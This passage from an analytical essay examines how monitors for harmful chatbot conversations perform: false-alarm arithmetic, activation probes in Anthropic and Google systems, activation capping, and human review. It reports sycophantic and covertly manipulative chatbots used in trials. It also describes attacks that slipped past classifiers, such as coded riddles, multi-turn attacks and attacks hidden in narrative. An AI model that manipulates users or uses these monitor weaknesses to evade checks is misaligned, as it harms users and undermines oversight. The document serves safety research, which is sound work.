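Even accurate knowledge of how a chatbot behaves may not protect people from its influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, but had no reliable effect on how far they believed they were in the right or on their willingness to repair the relationship. The MIT trial's measure was closer to people's opinion of the chatbot than to its influence on them.

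Other disclosures have changed what people believe. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots: Disclosing Persuasive Intent Reduces Persuasion* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot was intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. In the same trial, 29.5% of the control group remembered an AI label they had not been shown, which is a reason to be careful with self-reports. Karny and colleagues relied on participants' memory for their finding that people checked the dynamic display more often than the static one.

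*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect. In the trial, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as steering them towards risky financial decisions. About half saw tags under manipulative replies and could open an explanation with the relevant phrase highlighted. Everyone rated how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the chat. Beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim among people who saw the tags than among those who didn't. This measure doesn't depend on whether people agree with the tags, so it is much better evidence of protection than one that does.

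The chatbot recorded its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface based its disclosures on that record, which no real monitor would have. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text instead, their classifier's labels barely agreed with those of human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. A display based on activations would also make mistakes, and a trial of such a display would need to include them.

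Their pilot study, with 12 people, also raises a practical doubt about the MIT design. Participants rarely used a detailed panel beside the chat and found it overwhelming, but they did notice short tags under the messages. The researchers replaced the panel with a summary that users could open when they wanted. The MIT interface also keeps its charts beside the chat. Its participants had been told to study the chatbot's personality, which people seeking comfort at night are unlikely to do.

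Karny and colleagues also didn't select participants for vulnerability, and ten minutes is far shorter than the conversations in Moore and colleagues' logs. The display might make some delusions worse. A person who believes a chatbot loves them could take a growing "romantic" wedge as proof. Before offering such a display to people at risk, researchers would need to find out how those people interpret it and whether it changes what they do next, for example by leading them to end the conversation or call someone they trust.

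## Acting on an alarm in a deployed system

When harmful conversations are rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a company runs one on a million conversations, 0.1% of which turn harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. All of these numbers are invented:

```
harmful conversations       1,000 × 90%  =    900 true alarms
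harmless conversations    999,000 × 1%   =  9,990 false alarms

share of alarms that are right:   900 / 10,890 = 8%
```

Small error rates per turn add up over a conversation. Even with only a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each turn, a monitor would flag 4.9% of harmless 50-turn conversations if the errors were independent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). If every harmless conversation lasted 50 turns, the monitor would raise about 49,000 false alarms, and only 2% of all alarms would be correct. Real errors tend to cluster, so the monitor would flag fewer conversations but bother the same people repeatedly, such as a novelist whose writing about grief might keep setting it off.

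### How common the warning signs are

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns*. It also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT now has more than 900 million weekly users, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. If the percentages haven't changed, about 630,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.35 million show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

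Single messages with these signs are rarer still. OpenAI found signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.01% of messages, or 100 in every million, according to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025). A monitor with the invented error rates above would catch 90 of those 100 and wrongly flag about 10,000 other messages, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be right.

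These estimates describe what users wrote, and a person can show signs of psychosis while the chatbot responds well. Futurism's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens* describes a study that came closer to measuring harmful conversations. Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto ran almost 1.5 million Claude conversations through an automated analysis tool and found severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in about one in 1,300, or 0.08%. The study didn't confirm that anyone came to harm. As with any monitor, false alarms could also inflate the count. If the tool wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, those errors would make up nearly two-thirds of the conversations it counted.

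Users also tended to rate potentially harmful conversations more favourably than other conversations, so a company can't rely on complaints or thumbs-down ratings to find the ones its monitor missed. Outsiders have even less information. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) blames much of what the public doesn't know on the companies' deliberate opacity.

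### Activation monitors on real traffic

Anthropic and Google have both tested activation probes for use in their commercial chatbots, but to catch people seeking dangerous help. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's system for blocking requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers during every exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier built from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines their scores:

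```
final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × text classifier
```

Anthropic ran this system in shadow deployment for a month from December 2025, which normally means scoring real traffic without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the computing power of running a text classifier on every exchange. In about 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, testers found one serious weakness, and no attack got detailed answers to all eight target questions. Some of the flagged traffic may have been real attacks, so the false-alarm rate was at most 0.05%, but the real traffic doesn't show how many attacks the system missed.

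The second check matters because it removes false alarms. In the invented example, suppose it keeps 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 95% of the false ones. The 900 true alarms fall to 810 and the 9,990 false ones to about 500, so 62% of the remaining alarms are right, but the company misses another 90 harmful conversations. The second check helps in this way only if the two checks make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and a text classifier agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers, which is a good reason to combine a probe with a text classifier.

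Anthropic's earlier system judged replies without the messages that led to them, and attackers exploited this. For example, a user could ask a riddle in which "winter's breath" stood for hydrochloric acid, and the reply would look harmless by itself. When Cunningham and colleagues judged each reply together with the prompt, testers found serious weaknesses about half as often.

Their training method could also help with gradual harm. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score an exchange as it unfolds. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one start with the same words, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% chance of harm on those words, even though they are harmless in both. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the places where the probe already suspected harm. With z as the probe's score before it becomes a probability, and invented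 scores at three positions:

```
weight = e^z / (sum of e^z over all positions)

z          −3       −3        2
weight    0.007    0.007    0.987
```

The harmless opening hardly affects training. A clinician could likewise label the man's whole conversation harmful without training a probe to treat a complaint about a hum as a warning sign.

Google's probes look for requests for help with hacking. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini products. The probes in the study read only activations from the input, so they can raise an alarm before Gemini replies. Here is how the researchers' chosen probe compared with a text-only monitor, which was Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions to identify hacking requests:

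| Test | Probe | Text-only monitor |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security conversations with several turns | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks that build over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks hidden in a narrative | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the text-only monitor. Using the probe for most cases and sending only the 8% where it was least certain to the text-only monitor gave a lower overall error than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. However, the probe missed three times as many attacks when they built over several turns as when they were short, which is the most important result for detecting gradual harm.

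Kramár and colleagues set the threshold by giving the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the missed-attack rate. That weighting makes sense if an alarm blocks a programmer's work. A company might choose very different weights for suicide risk, where a miss could lead to a death and an alarm might only add a phone number to the reply.

Neither paper covers distress or delusion, and no company appears to have published error rates for an activation monitor that does. The low flag rate in Anthropic's test might not carry over to such a monitor, because many more people tell a chatbot about their troubles than ask one about nerve agents. Mills Rodrigo cites a panel of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, of whom 13.1% had asked generative AI for mental health advice.

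### What companies say they do for vulnerable users

OpenAI has mainly described changes to how ChatGPT responds. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80%. The company also expanded access to crisis lines, added reminders to take breaks, and began sending sensitive conversations to safer models. That last step requires some kind of monitor to identify sensitive conversations. The percentages measure the quality of the replies, so they can't show how often that monitor is wrong.

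In OpenAI's tests, the share of replies that followed its rules rose from 27% to 92% for prompts about psychosis and from 77% to 91% for prompts about suicide, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built its new mental-health tests around cases its models were handling badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

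More recently, OpenAI reported that its newer models followed its policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends. Even at 99%, a conversation with 30 replies would have a 26% chance of containing at least one that broke the policies, if failures were independent.

OpenAI also alerts parents in some cases. It began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, and the non-profit Common Sense Media tested it with more than a dozen accounts. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that alerts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders often came late or not at all, and arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account can take hours and that much of the testing may have ended before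 the controls were active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. The sample is small, but if alerts do depend on weeks of history, they would miss a teenager who is in most danger during their first conversation about suicide.

According to OpenAI's figures in the same report, the user took a break or left within five minutes in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a break reminder appeared. Some of them would have left anyway, so to measure the reminders' effect, OpenAI would need to compare teenagers who saw one with similar users who didn't.

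### Holding the model near its usual character

A monitor can also trigger a change inside the model. The activation capping that Lu and colleagues used keeps the reading on the Assistant Axis from falling below a minimum, τ:

```
h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

with v = (1, 0) and τ = 3:
h = (5, 4)    reading 5    unchanged
h = (1, 4)    reading 1    becomes (3, 4)
```

Here h is the activation and v is the axis, scaled to length 1. The cap changes only the part of the activation that lies along the axis. In the earlier example of the angel and the demon, it would raise both readings to the same minimum but would not change the number that distinguishes them.

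Lu and colleagues chose τ using 912,000 replies, some in the model's usual character and some in role-play. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the readings, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. They also report that the average ordinary assistant reply falls near the 25th percentile. This is puzzling, because the assistant should score near the top of a collection with so many role-play replies. Anyone repeating the method should check which end the percentile is counted from. If τ is close to the assistant's average, the cap will also alter many ordinary replies.

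Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so the researchers capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. As described earlier, these settings cut harmful replies to role-play prompts by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the settings using these same tests, so the results may be somewhat optimistic. Without the cap, at least 65% of the prompts produced a harmful reply, so more than a quarter would still have done so with it.

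The replays of harmful conversations described earlier also used this cap. But the researchers kept the user's messages fixed, so the replays can't show how a person would have responded to the better replies.

Capping checks every token and acts whenever the reading is too low, with or without an alarm about the conversation, so a wrong intervention would be hard to notice. For example, a novelist who asked for a bitter, ironic narrator might get a blander one. This problem would most likely show up in creative writing, which none of the four ability tests measures.

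### Telling the model what the monitor found

A company can also put the monitor's result into the model's instructions, without changing its activations. Shimgekar and colleagues did this with DelusionScore, their text-based measure of delusion-related language. At each turn of a simulated conversation, they gave the chatbot the score for the user's latest message. A positive slope means that the score rose over the conversation:

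| Chatbot | Slope without the score | Slope with the score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.019 |
| Llama | +0.018 | −0.019 |
| Qwen | +0.020 | −0.017 |

Without the score, the chatbots tended to build on the user's ideas, but with it they were more cautious and moved towards neutral questions or support that didn't confirm the belief. Two people also judged whether delusion-related language had decreased in 100 conversations, and their judgements matched what the researchers expected from each condition 88% of the time.

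The users were language models, though, and may have followed the chatbot's lead more readily than a person with a fixed belief would. The score could also fall because the chatbot changed the subject. We can't tell from the slopes whether the changing score mattered or whether any warning would have worked. Researchers could find out by giving some chatbots the same warning at every turn.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift*, from September 2026, helps separate when to intervene from what to say. Four language models played students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Their expression of ADHD symptoms faded as they talked. The researchers tried to prevent this with a two-sentence reminder of the role, the full description of the role, or a new instruction written by a monitor. The monitor compared the student's recent behaviour with its early behaviour on 18 symptoms and described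 what to correct. The figures show how much each method slowed the drift compared with no reminder:

| Content | On a fixed schedule | After detected drift |
|---|---|---|
| Short reminder | 22% | 27% |
| Full description | 35% | 38% |
| Instruction written by the monitor | not tested | 87% |

Sending reminders when the monitor detected drift was not reliably better than sending them on a fixed schedule. It also took more reminders, with the typical conversation receiving four or five instead of three. A reminder triggered by drift arrives only after the behaviour has changed. The monitor was far more useful for choosing what the reminder should say.

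The 87% probably overstates the benefit. The monitor received ratings on the same 18 symptoms used to measure success, so it could write instructions tailored to that measure. The study also measured whether a model stayed in character, which is a different goal from avoiding harmful replies.

Still, the idea is easy to apply. After the man's fourth message, a general reminder might tell the chatbot to be a helpful assistant. A specific one could point out that the chatbot has just confirmed his belief about the neighbour. It could then tell the chatbot to acknowledge his exhaustion, stop treating the belief as fact and encourage him to talk to his sister. An Assistant Axis reading couldn't supply those details, so the monitor would also need to read the text or track more specific traits.

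### Human review, privacy and wrong alarms

A person can judge context that an automated monitor misses, but false alarms take up most of the reviewer's time. At five minutes each, the 10,890 alarms in the invented example would take about 900 hours to review, and only 75 of them would go to harmful conversations. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in eleven out of twelve cases may also start dismissing harmful ones too quickly. Adding the second automated check would cut the work to about 110 hours. Even then, a reviewer would rarely finish before the chatbot's next reply, so human review is better suited to problems that develop over days.

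The right response also depends on what happens if the alarm is wrong:

| Response | Cost of a wrong alarm |
|---|---|
| Run a slower automated check | A little computing time |
| Tell the model what to correct | A more guarded reply |
| Show a crisis line | Someone who wanted to talk may feel dismissed |
| Send the conversation to a reviewer | A stranger reads something private |
| Alert a parent | A teenager's secret is out for good |

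A company could set a low threshold for running a slower check and a much higher one for contacting a parent. With one threshold for both, it would either run the check too rarely or contact parents too often.

A distress score is sensitive even before anyone reads the conversation. Shimgekar and colleagues warn that such scores may amount to health-related data, and that advertisers could use them to target vulnerable people. They call for consent, clear explanations of what a system infers, and defined steps for escalation. The design of the monitor can also reduce the risk. Cunningham and colleagues smooth their probe's score with a moving average, which requires keeping only one number from token to token. A company could delete that number when the conversation ends. But following someone's distress over several weeks would require the company to keep a record, which a leak or a court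 order could expose.

A wrong alarm can also hurt the person it is meant to protect. The woman grieving for her father had told nobody until she wrote to the chatbot. If a monitor wrongly flagged her sadness as suicidal intent and the chatbot abruptly switched to a scripted warning, she could conclude that talking about it was a mistake. For the man who suspected his neighbour, a notice that the company had detected signs of delusion would be evidence that someone really was watching him. In both cases, a reply that continued the conversation and gently suggested talking to someone they trusted would do less damage after a false alarm, and might still help if the alarm was correct.

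Companies could estimate how much harm false alarms cause by comparing users whose readings fell just above the threshold with users just below it. The two groups should be nearly identical, except that only one saw the intervention. If users just above the threshold were more likely to stop talking about their distress but no more likely to contact a crisis line, the alarm would probably be doing more harm than good at that threshold.
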